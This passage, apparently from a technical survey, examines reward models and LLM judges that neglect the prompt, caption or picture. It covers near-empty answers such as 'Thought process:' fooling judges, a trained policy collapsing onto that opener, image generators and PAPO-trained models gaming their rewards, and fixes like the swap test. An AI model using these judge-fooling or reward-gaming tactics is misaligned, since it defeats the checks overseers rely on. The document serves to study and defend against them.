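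Mao and colleagues swapped the prompt instead of hiding it. They took pairs of replies from two datasets used to train QRM-Llama3-8B, a released reward model, and scored them with prompts drawn at random from the same data. The score gaps within pairs still centred on their original values. *Poolwise* (2026), a study of released reward models, reports that replies to long prompts and replies to short prompts still differed substantially in score when all of them were paired with the same generic prompt.

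A gap between two replies' scores can be reasonable even if it persists under a random prompt. Both replies are then usually off topic, but a person forced to choose might still pick the better written one. The gap is a mistake when the new prompt should reverse the preference, or when neither reply deserves any credit.

### Splitting the reward in two

To measure how much of a score depends on the prompt, Mao and colleagues write it as a sum,

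r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y),

where r₂ is the *prompt-free reward* and r₁ is the *prompt-related reward*. For two given replies, the gap under prompt x splits in the same way, into Δr(x) = Δr₁(x) + Δr₂. Many splits satisfy this equation. The team chooses the one in which the prompt-related part, averaged over prompts, favours neither reply:

E[σ(Δr(x) − Δr₂)] = 1/2.

The average is over prompts that could have led to these two replies, with more weight on likelier prompts. The left side decreases as Δr₂ increases, so bisection can find the solution without training another model.

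Suppose reply A is a long technical account of how vaccines work and reply B is a plain three-sentence one. To use invented numbers, A outscores B by 3 when a medical student asks and by 1 when a ten-year-old asks, and the two prompts are equally likely. The solution is Δr₂ = 2, because subtracting 2 from each gap leaves 1 and −1, and σ(1) and σ(−1) average to one half.

| Who asks | Total gap in favour of A | Prompt-free part | Prompt-related part |
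|---|---|---|---|
| Medical student | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ten-year-old | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The child's prompt moves the reward model's score by 1 towards B, but the model's fixed preference for A is twice as large, so A scores higher both times. A policy trained on this reward would learn to give the child the technical account.

One extreme gap affects the prompt-free part, Δr₂, less than it affects a simple average, because σ flattens out. With three equally likely prompts and gaps of 7, 1 and 1, the mean is 3 but Δr₂ is about 2.1.

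The split also depends on the data. If only the medical student's prompt could plausibly have led to these two replies, all the weight falls on that prompt. Δr₂ is then 3 and the prompt-related part is zero, even if the reward model's scores depend heavily on the prompt. This could happen often, because long and specific replies often fit only one prompt. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a sum may not suit every reward model. They use the prompt-free part to choose training examples and do not use the prompt-related part as a reward.

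### Judges that accept almost nothing

Developers also use general language models as judges, especially where correct answers can take many forms. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and decides whether the response matches the reference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues began studying such judges after one of their training runs failed, and reported their work in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025).

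In that run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the policy diverged sharply from the original model despite a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. The trained model answered 94% of 5,000 other questions with only "Thought Process:" and most of the rest with phrases like "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these responses as correct. The policy collapsed almost as completely as the Lean translator trained on compiler feedback, even though this grader received both the question and the answer.

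The team then tested ten near-empty responses on three mathematics benchmarks and two general reasoning benchmarks. Four were a blank space or a single punctuation mark. The others were "Thought process:", the step-by-step phrase, and the word "Solution" in four languages. The table shows how often selected judges accepted them.

| Judge | Average | Highest rate for one response on one benchmark |
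|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Claude 4 Sonnet's highest acceptance rate was for a blank space on the MATH benchmark. Zhao and colleagues also searched a large collection of text for sentences similar to the ones they had tested. GPT-4o accepted one of these, "Let's do this step by step.", as an answer to half of the grade-school problems in GSM8K.

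These results fit the explanation based on gaps in pass rates. The Qwen2.5-72B judge accepted "Thought process:" as an answer on 67% to 91% of questions, depending on the benchmark. A 7-billion-parameter model probably answers hard questions correctly less often than that.

The judges in these tests are well over a year old, so the rates may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026. Even among the 2025 judges, average rates ranged from 6% to 81%, and high agreement with people on ordinary responses did not protect a judge. Qwen2.5-72B had a kappa of 0.88 with human graders (1 is perfect agreement).

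### Why hiding the question helped

Among the Qwen2.5 judges, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters offered the best balance, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions were easier to fool. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare their own answer, rather than the response, with the reference. They had occasionally seen Claude 4 Sonnet do this. To test this explanation, they removed the question from the judge's instructions, leaving only the response and the reference answer. The table gives average acceptance rates for the ten near-empty responses.

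| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME 1983–2024 | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

Hiding the task input thus made the grader much more reliable. In mathematics, the reference answer is enough for the judge to recognise a correct response, and without the question the judge cannot try to solve the problem itself. The larger judge improved least on NaturalReasoning, whose questions are open-ended. A judge may also need to see such questions to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, so the researchers recommend removing the question only for mathematics.

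Asking judges to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts had mixed effects. It cut the 72-billion-parameter judge's acceptance rate on Multi-subject RLVR from 51.4% to 5.3% but raised the smaller judge's rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%.

Targeted training worked better. The team took 20,000 solutions written by GPT-4o-mini, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples and trained a 7-billion-parameter judge, Master-RM, on the combined set. It accepted an average of 0.1% of the near-empty responses, none of which had appeared in its training data, and still agreed closely with human graders (kappa 0.90). But the fragments closely resemble the openers in the test, so the judge might still accept other kinds of empty response, such as a closing remark about having checked the answer. Judges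 can also wrongly accept long responses, as FormaRL's consistency judge did with translations full of invented names.

### Mismatched replies as training data

The standard training data for reward models lacks examples in which a good reply is wrong for the prompt. *RRM* was an early attempt to add them. For each prompt, the researchers borrowed the replies from two other examples and made 14 extra comparisons. Eight of these pair a reply written for the prompt with a borrowed one and label the first as better, even if annotators had originally rejected it. The other six pair two borrowed replies and label them a tie.

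The first kind trains the reward model to score a clumsy reply about bicycle tyres above a long, well-formatted one about Roman history when the user asked about tyres. The ties penalise any difference in score between two replies when neither fits the prompt, and so address the problem that Mao's team later measured.

An ordinary reward model already handled many of these cases, so its neglect of the prompt was far from total. The *RRM* team ran one on half of the extra comparisons and kept only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2, which left roughly 1.7 million of the 4.9 million tested.

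Training on the enlarged set raised the average score of a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B from 80.61% to 84.15% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Accuracy rose from 51.54% to 65.57% on difficult chat comparisons but fell from 94.58% to 90.62% on reasoning. The researchers then used each reward model to choose training data for a chat model. Using the new reward model instead of the original raised the chat model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.46% to 52.49% and shortened its average reply from 2,416 to 1,723 characters. Leaving out the ties lowered the win rate only slightly, to 51.73%.

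Fan and colleagues took mismatching further by using no human preferences. They cut web pages about mathematics into openings and continuations. For each opening in a batch, the true continuation was the preferred reply and the continuations of the other openings were the rejected ones. A batch of 32 openings gave 992 comparisons.

A reward model cannot do better than guessing on this loss without using the prompt. Suppose it ignores the prompt and scores continuation 1 higher than continuation 2 by d. Under opening 1, continuation 1 should win, so the pair contributes −log σ(d) to the loss. Under opening 2, continuation 2 should win, so the pair contributes −log σ(−d). The sum is smallest when d is zero, where each term is 0.69, the same as for guessing. With ordinary preference data, the loss has no second term, so a model that ignores the prompt can do well.

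After training on 11 million tokens, a reward model based on Llama 3.2 3B gained up to 7.7 points on RewardBench 2, a harder version of RewardBench. When the team cut the text only at the ends of sentences, the gain was 0.8 points. They attribute the difference to harder mismatches. When cuts were not limited to the ends of sentences, many of the other continuations in the batch came from the same page, so the model had to check the details of the opening and not only its subject. Absolute scores remained modest, at 36.2 for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 57.0 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the benchmark does not measure prompt neglect directly.

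### Other ways to make the prompt count

Mao and colleagues' training method adds no data. At each step, it calculates the prompt-free gap for each example in a batch and divides the examples into two clusters. The model trains on those with small or negative gaps, and most of the others return to the pool for later. If the prompt-free part already strongly favours the preferred reply, further training on that example would mainly strengthen a preference unrelated to the prompt.

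With Llama 3 8B and 300,000 comparisons, average RewardBench accuracy was 72% after ordinary training, 77% with RRM and 82% with this method. With Mistral 7B, the figures were 66%, 70% and 75%.

Mao and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly in a smaller experiment. They took pairs of replies from SHP, a set of preferences drawn from Reddit, copied some of them, reversed the labels in the copies, and changed the prompts to justify the reversal. If the preferred reply had been longer, for example, the new prompt also asked for a response "as short as possible". The same two replies now had opposite labels under different prompts, which should force a reward model to use the prompt. But ordinary training on this data lowered the average RewardBench score of a small Llama model from 52.0 to 46.4. The model learned the easy length preference in the copies and began to favour replies that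 people had originally rejected. Choosing examples by their prompt-free gap raised the score to 51.6. A few contradictory examples may therefore not be enough to make a model use the prompt if it can learn one side of the contradiction much faster than the other.

Dou and colleagues instead change the reward model's loss. A language model marks the parts of the context that matter for judging the reply, and an extra loss term trains the reward model to attend to them. On a summarisation task, policies trained with this reward model won 62% of comparisons against policies trained with a standard one and lost 29%. On prompts that tested harmlessness, they won 36%, lost 20% and tied the rest.

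Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, train a decoder to predict a representation of the user's intent from a candidate answer, and use its errors to guide the reward model's training. RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.22% to 86.83%. Most of these evaluations use RewardBench, which pairs each prompt with its own good and bad replies, so a gain on it could come from better use of the prompt or from better assessment of general quality.

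### The same replies under different prompts

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark that removes this ambiguity. Each of its 1,097 items has four replies to the same request in different styles, such as terse and formal or casual and detailed. Each reply has its own prompt, for which it is the best of the four. In an item about armed robbery, the terse, formal reply suits a prompt asking for a precise legal definition, and the casual one suits a prompt asking for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. Every prompt also has two paraphrases.

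Each reply is the right answer to one prompt and a wrong answer to three, so a grader can't pick out the right answer by general quality. A grader that ignored the prompt would rank the four replies the same way every time, so it would choose the best reply for exactly one prompt in four and get exactly half of the pairwise comparisons right. Zhou and Li tested 24 combinations of model and scoring method. The first row of the table is calculated. The last column shows how often a grader gave the same ranking for all three wordings of a prompt.

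| Grader | Pairs correct | Best of four correct | Same ranking for all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any scorer that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four together | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four together | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring one at a time | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |
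| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring one at a time | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |

The best graders clearly use the prompt, since they pick the right reply out of four about twice as often as a grader that cannot see it. They still choose the wrong reply about half the time. Large judges did no better than a specialised reward model with 8 billion parameters, and their rankings were much less stable.

DeepSeek-V3.2 seems to ignore the prompt almost entirely when it scores replies one at a time. Ties may account for part of this, because the benchmark counts equal scores as errors and a judge that gives whole-number ratings will often produce them. Stability is also a poor measure by itself, because a grader that never received the prompt would be perfectly stable.

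Language models wrote both the prompts and the replies, and the differences are only in style. Zhou and Li had two models review the data and a third settle disagreements, and they inspected 20% of the items by hand. They did not train policies with the graders, so it is unknown how much a better score on this benchmark improves what a policy learns.

### Biases that survive correction

A reward model that underuses the prompt has to rely on features of the reply, the best known of which is length. The experiments that trained chat models on length alone showed that it can account for much of what a policy gains from a learned reward. Developers have since tried to remove this bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics, using short and long versions of the same correct answer. The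 oldest model favoured long answers, but several newer ones penalised them and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one.

Other surface features also affected the models' judgments. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. On multiple-choice questions, every model favoured some answer positions over others.

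Fein and colleagues reduced these three biases without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over replies with a feature, such as hedging, and subtracted the average over replies without it. This difference gives a direction p, which they scaled to length 1. They then replaced each activation h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the component along p before the final layer calculates the score. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 barely changed, from 70.1% to between 69.3% and 70.1%, depending on the bias removed.

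*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of what to remove by estimating which features influence the scores most in each new dataset. It edits only the final layer. The paper tested the method on human comparisons in which style conflicts with people's preferences. Five reward models initially agreed with people on an average of only 33% of these pairs. Further training based on *RRM* raised this to 38%, and the edits raised it to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. Training on mismatched replies seems to help a reward model detect off-topic replies, but it does much less to stop the model from choosing the more attractive of two on-topic replies.

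Linear edits did not fix two of the biases that Fein and colleagues studied. The first was a tendency to give somewhat higher or lower scores to text typical of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models. The second was *sycophancy*, the tendency to favour replies that agree with the user. When the team took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion to the user's message, the models favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time.

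Sycophancy differs from neglecting the prompt because the reward model's score changes with the user's suggestion. A policy trained on such a reward would learn to attend closely to the user's opinion in the prompt. The suggestion is sometimes correct, and the edits that made the reward models agree less with wrong suggestions also made them agree less with correct ones.

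## Image tasks scored without the caption or without the picture

Unlike reward models for text, graders for image tasks often receive only half of the task. When a model draws a picture from a caption, developers may use a program that scores how attractive the picture is but never receives the caption. When a model answers a question about a picture, developers usually compare its answer with a key, and the grader never receives the picture.

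### Rewarding beauty alone

A text-to-image *diffusion model* starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the caption, until a picture remains. The caption is the task input x, and the picture is the output y. One common reward is the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small network that rates pictures from 1 to 10. Its score r(y) depends only on the picture, so a picture of a cat gets the same score whether the caption is "cat" or "dog".

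Unlike a pass/fail check, a graded score rarely leaves several policies tied for best. If nothing else restrains training, the best policy draws the same highest-scoring picture for every caption.

Denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), a 2023 method, treats each denoising step as an action and reinforces the steps that led to high scores. AIhub's *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (2023) shows that a model trained on an aesthetic score drifted towards minimalist black-and-white line drawings, although the captions were names of animals and asked for no particular style.

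*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced DRaFT, which is not strictly reinforcement learning. It calculates how small changes to the model would alter the score, then adjusts the model in the direction that raises the score fastest. On 45 animal captions, the pictures at first improved, then collapsed into very similar high-scoring images. *MIRA* (2025) reports that searching for starting noise that leads to high scores, without training the model, also produces pictures that stray far from the caption.

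### Which losses come from ignoring the caption

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes *semantic collapse*, where the content becomes unrecognisable, from *diversity collapse*, where the pictures become alike. Diversity collapse has more than one cause. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that maximising average reward causes it, however good the reward is. Even a scorer that took full account of the caption would score one picture of a dog highest, and the policy with the highest average reward would draw that picture every time.

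Similar pictures for one caption don't prove that the scorer ignored the caption. Similar pictures across different captions are better evidence, because a scorer that used the caption would not score the same picture highest for both "dog" and "cat". *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) measures variety both across all samples and within each caption. Its visual comparison had to use DDPO and DRaFT pictures from the last models saved before significant collapse.

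According to The Decoder's *New method improves Stable Diffusion without training data*, DDPO eventually destroyed all meaningful image content on all four of its tasks. One of those tasks rewarded matching the caption, so a grader's inability to see the caption does not explain this failure either. *GARDO* (2025) attributes such failures to pictures that leave the range in which the reward model is reliable, so that scores rise while quality falls. Any learned scorer can have this weakness, including one that sees the caption.

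In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator, Janus-Pro-1B, on several rewards separately. One was HPS, which predicts human preferences and gives attractive pictures higher scores, although it does receive the caption. Training on HPS raised the aesthetic score but lowered measures of whether the right objects appeared in the right arrangement. Training on an object detector, which checks for the things the caption names, had the opposite effect.

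Every reward also produced malformed pictures, with bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. The team assembled 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean and one malformed version, to test whether scorers could detect such artefacts. HPS scored the clean picture higher 53% of the time and the aesthetic scorer only 42%, which is worse than chance. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. These artefacts arise because the scorers do not detect errors in anatomy and structure, whether or not they see the caption.

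Hong and colleagues used the aesthetic score only as a measurement and did not train on it alone. Their results therefore show what happens when a reward favours beauty, but the older experiments are more direct evidence about rewards that do not depend on the caption at all.

### Adding a reward for matching the caption

If these faults have different causes, they should need different fixes. Hong and colleagues' scores on WISE, an image-generation benchmark, support this. The researchers built an extra reward, ArtifactReward, by refining a vision-language model's instructions until the model could tell clean pictures from malformed ones.

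| Reward during training | Match with caption | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| HPS and object detector | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 |
| All three | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 |

Adding the detector to HPS improved caption match, while adding ArtifactReward greatly improved realism but did little for caption match. The model trained with HPS alone also beat the untrained model on caption match here, even though its detector score fell during training. A reward that favors beauty but takes the caption as input can evidently still improve caption match.

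The largest DRaFT run combined the aesthetic score with HPSv2 and PickScore, two preference models that compare the picture with the caption. The original model drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly less than half the time, and the trained model almost always did. But it sometimes added rich detail when the caption called for a simple style.

Rewarding only the match with the caption can lower an image's scores for human preference. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, optimised an image generator for CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture fits a text. After 400 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 7.27%, but two human-preference scores had fallen by 2.78% and 4.38%.

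Developers can also limit how far training moves the generator from the original model. DRaFT stores the learned changes in a small set of added parameters, and multiplying these by a number below 1 partly reverses the changes. In the DRaFT experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty or stopping training early.

### Answer keys and unseen pictures

In visual question answering, the task input is a picture and a question, and the grader compares the model's final answer with a key. If the answer can only come from the picture, this comparison indirectly tests whether the model used it. But often the question can be answered without the picture. One benchmark question, for example, is which statement about making ammonia is wrong, and its text mentions that the reaction gives off heat. Anyone who knows the chemistry can answer from the text alone, so a model that doesn't use the picture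 passes as often as one that does.

In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with pictures on ViRL39K, a collection of visual reasoning problems, using GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They then tested it with the pictures blanked out or removed. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics.

| Picture at test | Trained with GRPO | Trained with DAPO |
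|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.0% | 55.8% |
| Blank | 59.8% | 55.4% |
| None | 58.3% | 56.3% |

The GRPO model kept 94% of its accuracy without the pictures and still scored higher than the untrained model did with them (43.0%). Gao and colleagues give no score for the untrained model without pictures, so it is unclear how much of the GRPO model's ability to answer without them came from training and how much was always possible on these benchmarks.

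Memorised test items may also have contributed. On a question about a bar chart of sales at two shops, the DAPO model listed the same figures without the chart as with it: 6 and 3 for one item, 9 and 5 for another, and 5 and 7 for a third. So many matches are unlikely to be chance, although Gao and colleagues call the figures hallucinated. The question may have been in the model's training data, or Gemini-3-Pro may have introduced the figures when it shortened the transcripts for publication.

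The 94% also depends heavily on the benchmark. In an exploratory test of five commercial and open models, *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) found that the picture added 1.2 percentage points of accuracy on a medical benchmark and 77.3 points on a document-reading benchmark. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) used questions that cannot be answered from the text alone, and removing the picture cut the accuracy of six open models to roughly 1% to 9%.

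### Training on grey rectangles

A model can need pictures at test time without having learned anything from them in training. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying the model's input while training Qwen2.5-VL-3B for 100 steps on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. The table shows the gain in percentage points over the untrained model, which scored 17.5% with pictures and 6.8% without.

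| Shown with each question in training | Gain when tested with pictures | Gain when tested without |
|---|---|---|
| The real picture | 23.8 | 3.6 |
| A text description of it | 17.1 | 3.7 |
| Nothing | 13.7 | 4.4 |
| A grey rectangle | 12.5 | 3.2 |

Training on grey rectangles gave about half the benefit of training on real pictures, and nearly four fifths with a 7-billion-parameter model. The share was similar on questions where the untrained model already gave a readable answer, so better formatting doesn't explain all of the gain. The models presumably got better at geometry and applied this to the diagrams they received at test.

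These results seem at odds with the 94%. On Geometry3K itself, the score of Gao and colleagues' GRPO model fell only from 40.2% to 34.1% without pictures, while that of Ye and colleagues' model fell from about 41% to 10%. The figures do not strictly conflict, because the models differ in size and training data and Ye and colleagues filtered the problems. But they show that generalising from one blind test is risky.

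*SeePhys Pro* (2026) found that models trained on blacked-out images improved even on physics problems that need the picture, and traced these gains to the text of the training questions. The gains shrank as the researchers deleted that text and were close to zero when none was left.

Training with real pictures can even make a model worse at reading them. Ye and colleagues tested this with pairs of coordinate plots that share a question but have different answers. A model must answer both correctly to score, so one that always gives the same answer to the same question scores zero. In two runs that also trained the part of the network that processes images, benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44% after 400 steps on Geometry3K, while accuracy on the pairs fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

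### Questions that cannot be answered blind

Ye and colleagues then kept the same kind of reward, half for a correct answer and half for format, but changed the questions. In one plot of labelled points, the model must find the point with the smallest y-coordinate and give its x-coordinate. That point is K8 at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. In the paired plot, K8 is at (6, −1), so the answer to the same question is 6.

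They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,880 such prompts, with 8 or 12 points per plot, and tested it on plots with 20. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5% after 100 steps. Across four pairs of shorter runs, training on real pictures led to accuracy 35.4 points higher than training on grey rectangles, which produced essentially no gain.

The explanation from gaps in pass rates fits this result well. Without the picture, the untrained model answered only 0.3% of these questions correctly, so using the picture earned far more reward than guessing. The grader still could not see the picture.

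The team also ran a version that kept the pictures but added captions from which the model could read the answer. The reward still climbed almost to its maximum, but the model learned much less about finding points. When tested with the picture alone, its score rose by 12.0 points instead of 32.3.

Developers may not need to replace all their training data with constructed questions. Training on a mixture with one third constructed questions raised accuracy on the 20-point plots by 27.5 percentage points, compared with 33.0 for constructed questions alone. Accuracy on ordinary problems was 51.9% with the mixture, close to the untrained model's 50.9%, but fell to 41.9% with constructed questions alone. Each mixture was run only once, and the evidence is limited to coordinate plots, where a program can guarantee that the answer depends on the picture.

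### How PAPO rewards attention to the picture

Where developers cannot rewrite the questions, they can change the training objective. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors by a model trained with ordinary GRPO and attributed 67% of them to misreading the picture. Their method, PAPO, encourages the policy to make predictions that depend on what the picture shows:

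1. The policy answers the question with the full picture, and the grader scores the answer as usual.
2. The system covers a random 60% of the picture's patches.
3. It calculates how probable the same answer would have been, token by token, with the masked picture.
4. Training favours answers that are correct and that become less probable when the picture is masked.

For a question q, picture I and masked picture I_mask, PAPO adds this term to the GRPO objective:

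γ · KL(π(y|q, I) ‖ π(y|q, I_mask)).

This term has a plus sign, unlike the ordinary KL penalty, so training pushes the policy's predictions with the full picture away from its predictions with the masked picture. The weight γ is usually 0.01 or 0.02.

In an invented example, a diagram marks a side as 10 units long. The policy writes "10" with probability 0.9 when it sees the diagram and 0.3 when the mask hides the label, so that token contributes log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. The word "therefore" has a probability of 0.8 either way, so it contributes nothing.

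PAPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy from 58.8% to 61.7%. On the four tests that depend most on the picture, the average rose from 54.1% to 59.4%, but three quarters of that gain came from one object-counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. In a manual review, perception errors fell by 30.5%. PAPO's largest reported improvement, from 55.0% to 63.2%, is over a DAPO model whose training collapsed partway, so it overstates what PAPO's added term contributes when training is stable.

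### How a policy can game the PAPO term

The term measures how much the predictions change, not whether the model read the picture correctly, and it has no upper limit. In the example, the policy could keep the probability of "10" at 0.9 with the full diagram and lower it from 0.3 to 0.0001 with the masked one. The contribution would rise from 1.1 to 9.1, although the model would read the diagram no more accurately than before.

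Wang and colleagues saw models collapse when the weight γ was too high. A 7-billion-parameter model with γ at 0.02 and no safeguard began inserting unrelated words into its reasoning. A 3-billion-parameter model was stable at 0.02 but collapsed at 0.04, where its average accuracy fell to 34.4%, compared with 47.9% for ordinary GRPO.

Blacking out the whole picture worked less well than masking part of it and made collapse more likely. Wang and colleagues suggest that a full blackout teaches the model to attend to the image regardless of its content. The model then only has to distinguish a picture from a black rectangle, whereas a partial mask leaves enough visible that the missing details matter.

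As a collapse developed, the policy's predictions became more random with both the full and the masked picture. Wang and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the randomness, or *entropy*, of both. This prevented the collapse at 0.02, and the 7-billion-parameter model reached 61.7% accuracy. A stronger ordinary KL penalty also prevented it, but accuracy reached only 60.4%. The entropy penalty did not prevent collapse at 0.04. A policy could also avoid the penalty by being confident with both pictures while still giving very different predictions for each.

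Gao and colleagues' method keeps a masking term like PAPO's and adds a penalty if predictions change when the picture has only had some noise added, so the policy cannot gain by reacting to every disturbance. On their six benchmarks it averaged 65.2%, compared with 63.7% for PAPO and 62.0% for GRPO. They report blind tests only for ordinary GRPO and DAPO, so the higher score does not establish that the new model relies more on the picture.

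### Rewards for describing the picture correctly

Other researchers reward accurate perception directly. In *Perception-R1*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) first tested whether rewarding correct answers had improved perception in two models. On 50 problems, they found no significant difference from the untrained versions, but the test was too small to settle the matter. For each model, the trained and untrained versions differed in perception on only six problems, so only a six-to-zero split would have been significant. The actual splits were five to one and four to two.

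Their remedy gives the grader a written list of facts about each picture, such as "GE = 10". They extracted these facts from a stronger model's correct solutions, and a manual check found 96% of them accurate. The grader, a judge model that never sees the picture, then rewards the share of the listed facts that the policy's response states correctly.

*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for such a list. Its system, MoCA, has the policy describe the picture in blocks separate from its reasoning. A text-only model receives the question and these descriptions, but not the picture. If it answers correctly, the descriptions earn a reward. When the policy's final answer is wrong but its descriptions passed this test, MoCA reduces the penalty on the descriptions, so that an error in reasoning does not discourage accurate descriptions.

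The table compares these approaches. In the last column, the collapses confirm PAPO's weakness, but the other entries are inferences from how each method works.

| Method | What it rewards | What it needs | How a model could pass without looking properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPO | Predictions that change when a mask hides the picture | A second calculation for each response | React to the mask instead of the missing details |
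| Perception-R1 | Stating facts on a prepared list | The list and a judge model | Infer the facts from the question |
| MoCA | Descriptions that let a text-only model solve the problem | A capable text-only model | Write the solution into the description |
| Ye and colleagues' paired plots | Correct answers | A program that generates the plots | Guess, which rarely succeeds |

MoCA would also reward an empty description on questions like the one about ammonia, because the text-only model can solve them from the question alone. Before training, developers could give the text-only model each question without a description and remove those it answers correctly.

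## Testing whether a grader depends on the input, and repairing it

Developers can screen a grader before training, as they can screen questions about pictures. The cases suggest a five-step procedure. Direct tests support some of the steps, and others are partly inferences.

| When | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Score outputs against the wrong inputs (swap test) | Researchers have run it on reward models; its use on other graders is an inference |
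| Before training | Score one empty output on every input (constant-output test) | Researchers have run it on judges; using the result to predict collapse is an inference |
| During training | Check whether outputs still reveal their inputs | Researchers have tested this on agents whose graders were not blind |
| If a test finds a fault | Require a content check before other rewards count | Experiments show that it beats either check alone; its advantage over adding the scores is an inference |
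| If wrong outputs still pass | Audit accepted outputs and correct the training | One small language model on an artificial task, and simpler simulations |

### The swap test

In the *swap test*, the grader scores each output against its own input and then against other inputs. The table shows invented scores from a *sighted* grader, one whose score depends on the input. Each column is a model's output for one of the four requests.

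| Request | Soup recipe | Definition of inflation | Bug explanation | Snow poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a soup recipe | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Define inflation | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Explain a bug | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Write a poem about snow | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The four correct pairs, on the diagonal, average about 0.83 and the twelve mismatched pairs about 0.08. A program that scores only formatting might give these results for the same outputs:

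| Request | Soup recipe | Definition of inflation | Bug explanation | Snow poem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a soup recipe | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Define inflation | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Explain a bug | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Write a poem about snow | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Every row is the same because the grader computes r(y). Correct and mismatched pairs both average 0.65, and the two averages would be equal for any other set of outputs.

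A bonus that depends only on the input, such as an extra 0.3 for every reply to the soup request, has no effect under GRPO. To exclude such bonuses, a team can compare two inputs and two outputs at once:

D = r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₁, y₂) − r(x₂, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂).

Any part of the score that depends only on the input or only on the output cancels in D. For soup and inflation, D is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.5 with the sighted grader and 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.4 = 0 with the blind one.

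To test a constraint checker, the team should swap the request and keep the constraint. If one prompt demands capital letters and another lower case, swapping whole prompts lowers the scores, and the checker appears to depend on the request even if it checks only the constraint. An answer key or test suite stands in for the request, so it should be swapped along with the input.

*Poolwise* describes a thorough version of the test for reward models. It scores each reply under random prompts, prompts with similar wording or meaning, prompts of similar length, and related prompts that ask for something else. It uses paraphrases of the original prompt as a control because they should barely change the score. In one comparison of nine graders, the one whose scores fell most under wrong prompts did not select the most helpful replies, so a bigger fall is not always better.

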